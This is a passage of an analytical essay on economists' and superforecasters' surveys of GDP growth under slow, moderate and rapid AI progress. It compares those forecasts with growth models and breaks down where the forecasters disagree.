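These figures are median forecasts of average yearly growth. The last column gives the typical respondent's 10th and 90th percentiles, so the median economist saw a one in ten chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid. The survey's headline figure of about 4% under rapid progress summarises the expert groups' forecasts.

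We can learn little about the effects of rapid progress from the earlier period, because it ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the deadline for AI to have the abilities described in the scenario. The later period begins about fourteen years after that deadline, so a short horizon can't explain why economists expect only 3.5%.

Karger and colleagues didn't ask about growth from 2030 to 2044, so if output tripled in the 2030s and growth then slowed, the table would not show it. But the economists' other answers make such a boom unlikely. Under rapid progress, they expect the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, only 24% more than the $80,610 it earned in 2023 at the same prices. If there had been a boom, most households would have gained little from it.

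The household forecast is hard to reconcile even with the growth forecast. Growth of around 3.4% a year would make the economy 2.3 times as large by 2050. Even if labour's share of income fell from 55% to 45%, as the economists expect, total labour income would rise by almost 90%. Higher inequality and a larger population could account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that people adjust the historical trend a little for each question without checking that their answers are consistent.

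### Models or past growth?

The economists' written explanations support this interpretation. They most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the answers too closely to the past.

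Anthropic's paper includes a separate survey of 10,980 American adults, carried out in August 2026. Respondents answered questions about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save, rather than forecasting GDP. When Anthropic put their answers into its model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI. With the model's 2% baseline, that implies average annual growth of 3.7% from 2025 to 2029, compared with the 2.4% the public forecast directly in the earlier survey. The samples and dates differ, and Anthropic supplied the remaining assumptions, but people seem to expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect.

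The economists' forecasts can also be checked against a growth model. According to Karger and colleagues, rapid progress would make GDP 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. By Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, automating a third to half of all tasks would add about that much if the displaced workers stayed idle, and 80% to 170% if they moved to other tasks. The economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the decline. But they expect unemployment of only 6%, so most people would still have jobs. A gain of just 25% therefore requires either that firms make very little use of AI's abilities for twenty years, or that the remaining weak links limit output unusually tightly.

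### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that disagreements about AI and growth are mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variation in growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
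| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects is therefore more than 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. Uncertainty is larger than both kinds of disagreement, and it increases when AI progress is rapid.

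This contrast is probably too sharp. The researchers asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, which together had an 86% probability. If one economist expected slow progress and another moderate progress, the calculation counted much of the difference between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Two people could also imagine very different robots from the same description of the rapid scenario. The researchers acknowledge that such differences could inflate the economic part, but judge from the written explanations that the effect is small.

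The result also depends on the economists expecting rapid progress to add little to growth. In the earlier period, they expect 3.3% growth under rapid progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If one economist thinks rapid progress is ten percentage points more likely than another does, and moderate progress ten points less likely, their average forecasts differ by only 0.07 points. If both expected 30% growth under rapid progress, the same disagreement would move their forecasts 2.7 points apart. The survey is good evidence that economists doubt capable AI would have large economic effects, but a group that took explosive growth seriously might disagree mostly about when the AI would arrive.

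### How much weight the slower figures deserve

One reason to trust the slower figures is that rich economies absorbed electricity, cars and computers without lasting growth anywhere near 15%. Investment in AI has also fallen far short of GATE's default run. The superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy and no stake in economists' theories, made forecasts close to the economists'. The economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, most of which are around 2%, so the economists are not simply repeating official projections.

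This record is weaker evidence about an economy that no longer needs workers, because electricity and computers still needed people to run them. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions with fairly short horizons, which did little to prepare them to forecast the late 2040s. Agreement between the groups is also less reassuring if they all based their forecasts on the same historical chart.

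New information about AI doesn't seem to change these forecasts much. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. That makes sense if adoption is the main obstacle, but not if the panel considered faster software without considering what robots could build.

The slower figures are the better guide to growth before 2030, because robot output is still tiny and even in Binder's model the first doubling takes several years. They are much less reliable for the 2040s, when growth depends on whether automated industry can expand itself. Anthropic's model excludes that possibility, Sytsma's allows it only at ordinary rates of investment, and the survey left it to each respondent's judgement.
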